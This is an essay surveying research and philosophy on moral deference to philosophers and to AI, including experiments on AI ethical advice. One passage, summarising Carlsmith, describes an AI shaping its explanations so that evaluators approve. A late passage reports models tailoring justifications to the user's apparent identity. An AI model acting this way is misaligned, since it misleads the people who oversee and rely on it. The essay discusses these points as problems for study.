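In these experiments the adviser was a friend with no special claim to know about ethics, and people might respond differently to someone they considered an expert. Schmittat and Burgmer, in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, asked 47 Americans recruited online to list groups or professions they regarded as moral experts. Of the 116 answers, 39 were religious figures or institutions, 24 were police, judges or other officials of the law, and 19 were social workers. Philosophers got 8 mentions, as many as medical staff. Only 38% of participants were sure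 that moral expertise exists.

The sample was small, but a later study with nearly 300 people helps to explain the result. Participants divided 100 points between good character and formal qualifications to show how much of each an expert should have. On average, they gave character 32 points for a medical expert and 58 for a moral expert. In another of the studies, people thought that experts in philosophy had less virtuous characters than moral experts and were less concerned with others. A doctorate in ethics is therefore good evidence of only part of what laypeople look for in a moral expert, and they give that part less weight than character.

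Professionals had similar views. When Schmittat and Burgmer told 27 German judges that the public considered judges to be moral experts, the judges mostly rejected that description. When asked who they would name instead, they gave 50 answers, including 22 that named clergy and 6 that named philosophers.

The expert analogy works only if laypeople defer to philosophers roughly as they do to doctors, and they do not seem to. They may still defer to priests, whose moral rulings are just as hard to check. But citing trust in priests will not easily persuade people to trust AI if they do not trust priests, or trust different ones. People who defer to a priest also usually share his religion and may believe that God or scripture supports his answers, which they do not believe about a chatbot's answers.

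### People like AI's moral advice

The public says it disapproves of moral deference, but it is often impressed by what AI models write about ethics. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice and considered the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

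Good writing could produce such ratings without good judgement. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 299 American adults who did not know the sources rated GPT-4's moral explanations above human ones. University undergraduates wrote the human explanations, however, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

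In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reduced this problem by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies and having it imitate him. They used 20 dilemmas from his column that were too recent to be in the model's training data. In a pilot study, readers who did not know the source of the advice preferred the AI's 57% of the time. A small panel of clergy and academics who work on ethics preferred it 55.5% of the time, which is too close to 50% to mean much with so few people.

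In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five of the dilemmas. Some saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. Others read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

The first group said whose advice they would like to receive, while the other two said which advice was more useful. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may therefore be partly due to the change in question, and not only to people losing their distrust when they see how good the advice is. The last two figures come from the same question about the same texts, so the difference between them, about 7 percentage points, is a fairer measure of how much the AI label put people off.

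None of these ratings measures deference. A reader can admire one of Appiah's columns and still think its conclusion is wrong, or prefer the AI's answer because it agrees with what she already believed. To detect deference, an experiment has to measure whether people change their minds, and whether they do so because of the reasons given or the recommendation itself.

### Do they defer to it?

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two. They used minor dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each side. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read one of the arguments for each dilemma, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy." They then marked what should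 be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, and the adviser's label made no significant difference. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, by 58 points to 51, but his advice was not significantly more persuasive. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff likewise found AI advice as persuasive as human advice. When AI and human advice conflicted, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed.

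The second study by Landes and colleagues gave 490 people some experience of an adviser before the test. Half talked to a chatbot that gave sensible answers, and half to one that gave absurd answers, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated the second chatbot far lower, but they did not use this track record when judging its later advice. When each chatbot then appeared to give the same advice about a dilemma such as the laptop, the bad one was about as persuasive as the good one.

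In the earlier studies, people might simply have been weighing the arguments. The third study tested this with 663 people, who all received selfish advice. One group got the original arguments. Another got a bare recommendation, padded with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and the original arguments were not significantly more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option.

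Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice separately, unless something in it looks obviously wrong. This deference is odd because it hardly depended on how reliable people thought the source was.

This result calls for some caution because nobody actually had to sell a laptop, and a shift of 7 points out of 100 may only mean that someone became a little less sure. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the shift could come from second thoughts. Most importantly, adults have plenty of experience with promises and relatives. They may be more willing to change their answers on a question like this, where little is at stake, than on abortion or the existence of God. They might change their answers even more on the moral status of digital minds, where many people have no settled opinion.

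Participants mildly disapproved of Eleanor for taking a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, yet similar people shifted their own moral answers on a chatbot's word alone. Perhaps they didn't notice that they were deferring. The comparison with Frederick Shields matters more for the expert analogy. An AI influenced people about as much as a philosopher did, as we would expect if the analogy held, but nothing in the comparison suggests that they treated the philosopher as an authority whose reliability justified that influence.

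### Slow influence

A defender of the analogy could say that philosophers influence people in ways these experiments don't measure. Few people consult an ethicist, but many hold views that philosophers once had to argue for. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian philosopher and jurist, attacked torture and the death penalty in 1764, and in 1786 Grand Duke Leopold of Tuscany, who admired his work, abolished both. Bentham's argument against punishing sex between men took much longer to be accepted, and most people in Britain who now agree with him probably don't know he made it.

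One can sometimes trace a philosopher's influence from person to person. In 1974 Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher, took the philosopher Peter Singer's evening class on the ethics of how humans treat animals. Two years later Spira was leading the protests that ended experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History. He later pressured the cosmetics company Revlon into paying for research on alternatives to animal testing. Someone who buys shampoo labeled "not tested on animals" may owe that choice partly to Singer's class.

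Philosophers have influenced laypeople, but little of that influence comes from deference. Spira read Singer's arguments and found them convincing. The shopper may well be deferring to someone, but more likely to her parents, her friends or the law than to a philosopher whose name she doesn't know. A history that includes only Beccaria, Bentham and Singer also makes philosophers look like better guides than they have been. Aristotle defended slavery, and slaveholders were still citing him in the nineteenth century. Kant insisted that murderers must die.

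Slow influence also gives other people time to object. In the nearly two centuries between Bentham's essay and the change in British law in 1967, clergy, judges and voters opposed his conclusion, though most of them had never read him. Someone who asks an AI about digital minds and acts on its answer the same day leaves no time for such opposition.

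## Are laypeople right not to defer to philosophers?

The public's low deference to philosophers counts against trusting AI only if the public is being reasonable. If people should defer to philosophers but don't, a defender of the expert analogy can argue that people should take the word of both philosophers and AI on questions nobody can check. The analogy would no longer describe what people already do, but the advice might still be good.

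Someone might reject philosophers' advice because they think philosophers' answers are no better than other people's, or that nobody can show they are. An AI could overcome this objection by being demonstrably better than philosophers. But someone might also think that people should work out right and wrong for themselves, however reliable their advisers are, and no improvement in AI would overcome that objection.

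### Are philosophers better judges?

Even when nobody can check an answer, psychologists can test whether people change it for irrelevant reasons. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

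Philosophers and other participants read about a runaway boxcar that was about to kill five people. In one case, someone could save the five by flipping a switch to send the boxcar down a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. In another, someone could save them only by pushing a hiker into its path. Participants rated how good or bad each action was. Of those who read the switch case first, 24% gave both actions the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read the pushing case first. The order of the cases has no bearing on whether pushing is as bad as flipping the switch, yet it influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced everyone else.

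Specialists in ethics did no better. Some participants read about a trapdoor instead of a push, and across both versions, 26% of the ethics specialists rated their two cases equally in one order and 56% did in the other. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order affected them less.

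Another problem concerned a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the question described the results as lives saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When it described the same results as deaths, 79% did. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%. (All four include answers to a similar problem about a nuclear accident.)

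These figures limit how reliable the philosophers can have been. If the gamble is right, it is right under both descriptions, so 32% of philosophers were correct under one and 79% under the other, an average of about 56%. If the certain rescue is right, the average is about 44%. Either way, they did about as well as chance. The calculation assumes that one of the programmes is better, but each saves 200 people on average, so perhaps neither choice is a mistake.

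Philosophers' views on general principles may be steadier than their judgments about cases. In a 2012 study of more than 300 philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also changed how many accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. With one order 62% accepted it, and with the other 46% did. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference.

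Some philosophers reply that their training makes their judgments about cases more reliable than a layperson's, just as a mathematician's training makes her more reliable about mathematics. Rini discusses this reply in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. It has the same weakness as the expert analogy, because philosophers, unlike mathematicians, can't prove that their training works.

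The best evidence for the reply is Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers by making a noise that draws a shark away from them, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to say he should make the noise if the question mentioned the swimmers' rescue than if it mentioned the fisherman's death. The wording made no significant difference to the philosophers' answers, although they were still biased on a version of the disease problem. Across all five scenarios, the philosophers' bias was smaller, but not significantly so. Wiegmann later acknowledged that even their advantage on the shark case would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing several biases at once, though he still expected another study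 to find it.

All these experiments measured quick reactions to puzzles, whereas a philosopher's published view usually comes after years of work and criticism from colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on such cases, would have changed her mind because of the order in which she considered them. They also cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects on the disease problem than college students were, so experts can do badly on these puzzles and perhaps still be good at their jobs. But an intelligence agency can compare its analysts' forecasts with what happened, while philosophers have no such record to offset a poor result.

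How ethicists behave may also be evidence of how well they understand ethics. In a 2014 study, Schwitzgebel and another philosopher, Joshua Rust, surveyed nearly 600 American professors. Of the ethicists, 60% said it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other departments. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, and the ethicists were about as likely to reply as the other professors.

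This doesn't show that the ethicists are wrong about meat, since a doctor who smokes can be right about smoking. But laypeople who look for good character in a moral expert, as most of Schmittat and Burgmer's participants did, cannot assume that an ethicist behaves better than a chemist.

Philosophers have also made terrible moral mistakes. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Should You Defer to Ethical Experts?*, mentions Aristotle's defence of slavery, the consensus among philosophers in favour of the First World War, and Kant's views on subjects including wives, servants and homosexuality. Kant wrote that a child born outside marriage is born outside the law, so the state can ignore its killing.

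Such examples don't show that laypeople were better judges. Aristotle argued against people who thought slavery was unjust, but most free Greeks accepted it, so a neighbour who refused to defer to him would probably have accepted it too.

A layperson deciding whether to defer to a philosopher needs to know whether the philosopher is more reliable than she is. Philosophers know many more arguments than she does, but they seem to react to cases much as she does. So she has only a weak reason to defer, but she also has no reason to be confident in her own opinion. Drake Thomas, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, wrote that if historians hotly debated whether a Chinese dynasty fell in 206 or 207 BCE, he wouldn't take that as a sign that he could pick his favourite year.

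### Would it be all right to defer to a perfect adviser?

Much moral deference is deference about facts. A vet who says it is wrong to boil lobsters alive may know more than her listener about whether lobsters feel pain. Philosophers call moral deference *pure* when someone accepts a moral claim from a person who has no more non-moral information than they do. In the population example, everyone already knows how many people there are and how happy each of them is, so deferring about which population is better is pure moral deference.

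Eleanor, the worried meat-eater in Brick's experiments, comes from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Alison Hills. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) thinks that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, because a reliable friend told her, but that she doesn't understand why. If she did, she could explain it in her own words and work out what to think about similar cases, such as eating oysters. Similarly, someone who accepts an AI's word that deleting the pleading program is wrong may not know whether it is also wrong to pause the program for a year or edit its memories.

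Eleanor could ask about oysters too. It would be tiresome to keep consulting a philosopher but easy to keep consulting an AI, so AI weakens the practical side of the objection. Hills also has a moral objection, which the constant availability of AI does not weaken. She thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change just because somebody told him to does the right thing, but Hills would give him no moral credit.

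But understanding can come later. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is valuable but denies that this makes it bad to accept someone's word in the meantime. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen similarly distinguishes between forming a belief on someone's word and keeping it on that basis. If you tell him that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, he sees little harm in believing you at first. It would be disappointing if your word were still his only reason twenty years later, though nobody would mind that for a belief about the foxes' mating habits.

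Robert Howell's objection concerns character. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (online in 2012, in print in 2014), he imagines a moral-advice app that people *know* to be reliable, and he finds that something still seems wrong with those who simply defer to it. One of them, Gary, wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own judgment, so he looks up every moral question. Howell accepts that Gary's actions may be right, and even thinks people should often defer if the alternative is a serious risk of doing wrong. But a generous person gives money partly because she cares about the people who need it, whereas Gary may learn from the app that he should give and feel nothing except the loss of the money.

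Howell compares this with someone who accepts an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but still doesn't enjoy it. He also thinks understanding can't be all that matters, and describes a woman, Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings but can't explain her reasons. Hills replies that people who reach a moral view by themselves may not care much about it either, and that taking good advice could be the first step towards caring.

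David Archard, a political philosopher, argued in 2011 that moral philosophers shouldn't want the public to defer to them, because deference would conflict with people's autonomy and with democracy. If most voters took one adviser's word on abortion, a referendum would mainly record that adviser's opinion, whether the adviser was a professor or an AI. The democracy objection seems stronger than the autonomy objection because, as Howell notes, a person can freely choose to defer.

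Other objections depend on whether the adviser is reliable. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath raises a problem for people who believe in objective moral facts. If such facts exist, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, so deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer. It doesn't, and one possible explanation is that we have trouble telling who the experts are. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that deferring about morality is suspicious in the same way as deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

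Professorships and publications might seem to identify the experts, and Schwitzgebel thinks that, from a bird's-eye perspective, our best guess is that the experts are right. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli replied in the comments that he doubts such a perspective exists. He considers Frances Kamm, a leading ethicist, clearly smarter than he is but wrong about ethics, and he feels no pressure to regard her as a better moral judge. If ethics is a cognitive island, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he is being stubborn or reasonable.

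Hills doesn't think doubts about reliability can fully explain why people are reluctant to defer, because those doubts apply equally to their own judgment. Someone who thought moral questions were too hard for anybody to judge should have no opinion on them, but people who refuse to defer usually want to make up their own minds.

We can sort these objections by imagining that everyone knew the Google Morals app's answers were correct. Framing effects, Aristotle's mistakes and the difficulty of finding the experts would no longer be reasons to ignore it. But Eleanor still wouldn't understand why eating meat was wrong, Gary might still feel nothing for the people he helped, and the voters would still be letting someone else make up their minds for them. These last three objections apply to every adviser, so they can't justify trusting a philosopher more than an AI, but they do count against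 deferring more to both. The doubts about reliability apply only to an adviser whose reliability nobody has established. On uncheckable questions that currently includes both philosophers and AI, but a future AI might no longer be open to these doubts if someone found a good way to establish its reliability.

The objections about understanding and character also apply mainly to moral questions. Whether the pleading program is conscious is not itself a moral question, and someone who takes an expert's word on it needn't be unkind. According to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks that much of philosophy, including metaphysics, aims at seeing for oneself why something is true. That may be a good reason for a student not to defer, but a company deciding what to do with a million copies of the program mainly needs the right answer, so the important question for it is reliability.

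### When is it worth deferring anyway?

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, disputes that moral deference is strange, pointing out that people rely on moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it is fair to ask his parents, who are richer, to pay more than hers. They ask a friend because they would benefit from the money and don't trust themselves to be impartial. They already know his parents would happily pay, so they don't need the friend to tell them how his parents would react.

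Some people may also be better than others at noticing certain kinds of wrong. Sliwa compares moral skill to reading X-rays, which takes practice. A student from a minority group may have had more practice at recognising racist remarks than her white classmates, so they may do well to trust her if she says a joke they find harmless is racist.

Sliwa thinks the more disturbing examples mislead us. She imagines a man who sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether to save the child or his expensive suit. His question is shocking because he ought to know the answer already. Given that he doesn't, it is good that he asks and listens.

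These examples show that a ban on moral deference would be absurd, but they give less support to deferring to philosophers or AI about population ethics. Tom and Sara already care about fairness and need help applying it to their case, and they have chosen a friend whose judgment they trust. Sliwa doubts that there is a sharp line between learning to apply a moral norm and coming to accept it. Even so, a person who is unsure whether average or total well-being matters can't choose an adviser by checking who has been right about it before.

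Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, gives a more general argument. He thinks we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose a farmer has a 30% chance of being mistaken about whether it is wrong to keep his hens in cages, and his sister has only a 10% chance. If he goes by his own opinion instead of hers, he triples the risk of wronging the hens. It would be strange for the farmer to justify this by saying he wanted to think for himself. On Enoch's view, deferring in such a case can be admirable and even morally required.

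Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about moral deference, and he explains this by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments. We expect the farmer to be troubled by what happens to the hens. If he has only his sister's word, he may be troubled only by the thought of doing something wrong. Enoch can therefore agree with much of what Howell says about character without concluding that the farmer should ignore his sister.

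Schwitzgebel's archery comparison helps show when the risk of being wrong should matter more than thinking for oneself. Sosa had compared philosophical reasoning to archery, where the archer wants to hit the target through her own skill and not because someone guided her hand. Schwitzgebel agrees that an archer in a contest should rely on her own skill. But a hunter who needs dinner should take any help he can get, and Schwitzgebel thinks ethics outside the classroom is more like hunting. If eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, it matters more that people stop eating it than that they each work out why it is wrong.

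He is still drawn to thinking for oneself, and considers four defences of it. First, the supposed experts may not be experts. Second, understanding may be valuable enough to be worth some moral mistakes. Third, philosophers may make more progress if some of them stubbornly defend unpopular views. Fourth, an apology may be better if it comes from real insight into the harm. He fears that none of these is quite sufficient. The third is especially weak as a defence of laypeople, because philosophers could keep arguing among themselves while everyone else followed the majority.

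Even on meat, it's unclear what following the majority would mean. Schwitzgebel believes most American ethicists probably object to eating factory-farmed meat, but in the PhilPapers survey philosophers as a whole were almost evenly divided about eating meat.

The comparison with hunting also overlooks how hard it is to judge an adviser on uncheckable questions. A hunter soon finds out whether his helper is any good, because he either eats or goes hungry, but a company that follows bad advice about the pleading program may never find out that it was bad. High stakes make it more important to have a reliable adviser, but they don't make any particular adviser reliable. Enoch's argument has the same limit, because the farmer should defer only if he has good reason to believe that his sister is less likely to be wrong than he is.

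Someone who takes the stakes seriously can also be cautious without deferring. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that deletion would wrong the program, it could store the copies on a disk while the debate continues. That would make sense if storage is cheap and deletion might be a grave wrong, but it wouldn't help if keeping the copies switched off could also wrong them.

### Could philosophers help without telling people what to believe?

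In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) suggests a role for philosophers that doesn't require the public to take their word on what is right. He distinguishes strong moral experts from weak ones. Strong experts know which moral theory is correct, or at least reliably believe the correct one, and can work out what it implies. Weak experts know several theories that might be correct and can work out what each implies, but they may not know which is true. Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers can help the public as weak experts even if none of them is a strong one.

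Someone drawn to average utilitarianism may not have thought of the torment case, and someone who prefers to count total well-being may not have thought of the ten billion barely happy people. A philosopher can point out both problems and say which other theories share them. The listener then decides which theory has the more acceptable consequences. A listener who knew about only one theory's problems might reject it in favour of something worse.

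The evidence supports trusting philosophers about what a theory implies more than it supports trusting their judgments about what is right. Mintz-Woo thinks the biases Schwitzgebel and Cushman found mainly affect judgments about what is right, not the ability to see what follows from a theory. He cites research by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, who found that studying philosophy predicted stronger reasoning skills. Other philosophers can also check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, much as mathematicians check a proof. A layperson who can't follow the argument may therefore have good reason to trust philosophers about what a theory implies. The expert analogy works fairly well here and would support similar trust in an AI whose arguments other people had checked.

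Mintz-Woo recognises that philosophers would have to write clearly enough for the public to understand, and that much of their work is now behind paywalls. An AI could help by explaining the arguments in ordinary language to anyone who asks.

A weak expert still decides which consequences to mention. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers may argue for their favourite theory if they can expect others to present the alternatives. A philosopher who is the only adviser to a patient or a commission should usually set out a range of theories. The same reasoning applies to an AI that somebody consults without other advisers.

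The proposal also leaves the final decision to people whose moral judgment may be poor. A cruel person could learn what each theory implies and choose the cruellest. Mintz-Woo accepts that people will weigh the consequences differently and may not all agree. For Enoch, that would be a reason to defer to a better judge if one could be found.

A person can also defer without adopting someone else's values. Howell describes a believer who asks his priest whether to lie to his parents when they ask if they were good parents. The believer thinks he should be honest and should honour his father and mother, and he wants the priest, who shares both values, to tell him which matters more here. Howell finds this less troubling than accepting a new value on the priest's word. But it requires a priest who will weigh honesty against honouring one's parents roughly as the believer would if he thought about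 it long enough.

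## Does shared human nature give a reason to trust people that AI lacks?

A believer who asks his priest about lying to his parents can trust the answer partly because he and the priest have similar minds and upbringings. If this kind of similarity is a reason to trust someone on a question nobody can check, people may have a reason to trust a human philosopher that doesn't apply to an AI.

Philosophers defend this idea with two arguments. One starts from the trust that everyone has to place in their own mind, and the other from the possibility that right and wrong depend partly on what humans value.

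### From trusting yourself to trusting other people

The philosopher Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), starts with the point that nobody can show that their faculties are reliable without using them. To check your memory against a diary, for example, you have to trust your eyes to read it and your memory to retain what you read. People rely on their faculties anyway because they have no alternative, and Foley thinks this is reasonable if the reliance survives careful reflection.

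He then argues that anyone who trusts herself in this way should trust other people too:

1. I trust my own faculties and opinions, although I can't prove that they are reliable without relying on them.
2. Other people's faculties are broadly like mine, and their opinions, like mine, come largely from parents, teachers and the people around them.
3. It would be inconsistent to trust my own opinions and give no trust to those of people who resemble me in these ways.
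4. Therefore, I should give other people's opinions some trust, unless I have a particular reason not to.

In a 1994 paper, Foley called the authority that this view gives strangers "fundamental". He contrasted it with "derivative" authority, which depends on our having reasons to think someone is especially well placed to know. A doctor's authority about kidneys is derivative because it depends on her training.

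Linda Zagzebski makes a similar argument in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She adds that each of us shares a natural desire for truth with other normal adults, and concludes, "The default position is trust, not distrust."

The second premise is in doubt for an AI. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, and its developer then trains it further to give useful answers. It has no childhood or human brain, but it has one of the two likenesses Foley mentions, at least in part, because its answers come largely from human writing, including many of the books that shaped their readers' opinions. Someone who thinks common sources are enough could extend a little of Foley's trust to a model. Zagzebski's version is harder to extend, because it is doubtful that a model has a natural desire for anything.

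The argument from shared human nature may not work for humans either. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, accepts that normal people are reliable about obvious matters, such as whether they have bodies, but nobody needs to rely on others for those. On a less obvious question, such as which laptop is the best value, a person's reliability depends on what she has studied and how careful she is. Common influences support only a narrower kind of trust, in people from a similar background.

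Fricker also rejects the third premise. She imagines someone who can escape a deadly predator only by crossing a ravine on a rotten-looking bridge. He can consistently cross it and later refuse to cross other bridges that look just as rotten. In the same way, I can consistently refuse to rely on a stranger's mind even though I have to rely on my own.

The bridge is a good answer to someone who trusts himself only because he must. But most people also believe that their minds usually get things right, and if they think this is because they have normal human minds, they have some evidence that other people's minds usually do too. Fricker accepts that form of inference but denies that having a normal human mind makes anyone reliable about anything interesting. In ethics, her claim would be hard to test, because we would need to know which people had the right answers.

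Even if Foley is right, his argument gives no more reason to trust experts than anyone else. A plumber and a professor of ethics share the same human nature, so both get the same initial trust. If they disagree about whether ten billion barely happy people are better than ten million very happy ones, the argument gives no reason to believe one over the other. Goldman thinks no default principle of this kind helps in choosing between experts who contradict each other. He also notes that Foley gives people more reason to trust themselves than others when the two conflict, so someone who already has an opinion about population ethics would have little reason to give it up.

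Resemblance also can't show that another person is a better judge than I am. Suppose a woman thinks she is right about 60% of hard moral questions, and she gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that deleting the pleading program is wrong. A stranger tells her that it is wrong. If all she knows about him is that he is much like her, she should assume that he is right about 60% of the time too. By the formula for updating on a verdict, her probability should rise to about 0.39, so she should still think he is probably mistaken. To take his word, she would need evidence that he is more reliable than she is.

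An AI therefore loses very little by lacking this initial trust. The expert analogy is about believing someone because she knows better, and shared human nature is not the reason to think that a dentist knows better than her patients.

### Philosophy the way humans would do it

The argument from values gives human nature a larger role. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, set out a version of it in January 2026. He thinks one of philosophers' main tasks is to work out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. They propose a general account of knowledge or right action, compare it with their reactions to particular examples, and revise one or the other until the two fit.

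Digital minds would require a lot of this work. Our idea of death comes from creatures that each have one body and live once. If a company deletes one copy of its pleading program and leaves 999,999 identical copies running, has anyone died? One could answer no, because the same character and memories survive in the other copies, or yes, provided the program was conscious, because that copy's experience has stopped. Both answers fit everything people have said about human deaths, since no human has ever been copied.

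Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He suspects there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to such a case. People may still want someone to extend those practices in a particular way simply because it is theirs, and they may be unable to describe it. So he wants AIs to do philosophy that is "human-like", not just good or correct. He thinks teaching them to do this might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics. In his view, alien species might well arrive at our methods for predicting whether a new machine is safe, but he is less confident that they would arrive at our ethics.

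If he is right, a human philosopher has an advantage that doesn't depend on her training. She starts with human reactions and revises them in human ways, so she is more likely to end up with a view that other humans would accept if they thought about it for long enough. An AI might start with a slightly different concept of honesty, or refine the same concept differently. Carlsmith doesn't think every such difference matters, because two people with slightly different ideas of honesty will still agree about most lies. The differences matter most in borderline cases such as the deleted copy.

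Carlsmith distinguishes being *able* to do human-like philosophy from being *disposed* to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to, since they would know better than we do how humans would extend their ideas. Making sure that they actually reason that way is harder. An anthropologist may be able to predict how village elders would settle a new kind of dispute while thinking the elders are wrong. If someone asks her what ought to happen, she could give the elders' answer or her own.

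Ethics gives developers no results to compare with a system's answers, so they might ask people whether they approve of the answers. Carlsmith points out that even this may fail, because an AI might foresee that people will approve if it explains the case one way and disapprove if it explains it another way. Developers can instead train models on good examples of human moral reasoning, as he recommends, and study how the models extend that reasoning to new cases.

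The philosopher Dan Kaufman doubts that such training could be enough. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) argues that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presuppose human feelings, and asks how software could help anyone understand things it cannot feel or care about. He thinks that philosophy is more like literature than science, and that it expresses its author's outlook. This would explain why a reader might want a human author. But it would also be a reason not to defer to philosophers, since few people think they should adopt a novelist's outlook on her say-so.

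In reply to worries like Kaufman's, Adelstein says that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that current models' answers already reflect the view that pointless agony is bad. He suggests that if only a conscious being can understand why pain is bad, people could create conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. That would require knowing which AIs are conscious, and this is one of the questions people want help with.

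### How closely do models' moral judgments match people's?

In an early comparison from 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 closely matched people's average ratings of 464 moral scenarios, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a correlation across many scenarios can be high mainly because everyone agrees about the easy ones.

In 2025, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues studied harder cases. They collected 1,618 real-life dilemmas, each judged by multiple people, and tested whether models' verdicts would split the same way people's did. The models matched people only when most people agreed, and the match got much worse as disagreement grew. The researchers also sorted the reasons given into 60 values and found that the models drew on a narrower range than people did.

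An adviser can fail to reproduce a split in public opinion without being a worse adviser, because a human philosopher also gives one answer where the public gives several. But the result undermines the reply that models have absorbed human values from human writing, because models match human opinion worst on contested questions, where a shared starting point would matter most.

Also in 2025, the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When moral rules conflicted with saving more lives or doing more good, the models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the question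 was worded. Depending on the wording, such a model might advise against reporting a colleague or against keeping quiet about him.

Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause of both biases. So a model trained on human writing can still acquire non-human habits in later training. Developers change this later training between releases, so newer models may have lost these biases or gained others.

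A model may also reach a human verdict for reasons that most humans wouldn't give. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and a range of models on 500 cases covering five areas of morality. The models often reached the same verdict as the majority of people, but even then they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what people deserve. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes a related mismatch, in which models judge behaviour much as people do but attribute it to different motives.

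People who agree about familiar cases for different reasons may disagree about new ones. Two people might agree that it is wrong to break a promise to visit your grandmother, one because she would be hurt and the other because promises should be kept. If she has dementia and won't remember the promise, they may disagree. So a model's agreement with us on 500 ordinary cases is weak evidence that it will extend our concepts to digital minds as we would.

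The reasons that people and models give may not be what produced their verdicts, so these studies don't prove that the underlying judgments differ. People who agree on a verdict often have different reasons too. Models can also be inconsistent, as humans can. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' judgments about particular cases didn't match the principles they endorsed, and models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the user.

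### Which humans, and which questions?

The argument from values assumes that human philosophers start with roughly the right values, but people's values differ. In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues gave versions of the runaway trolley problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people were more willing to divert the trolley towards one person than to push someone in front of it. But the proportion who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries.
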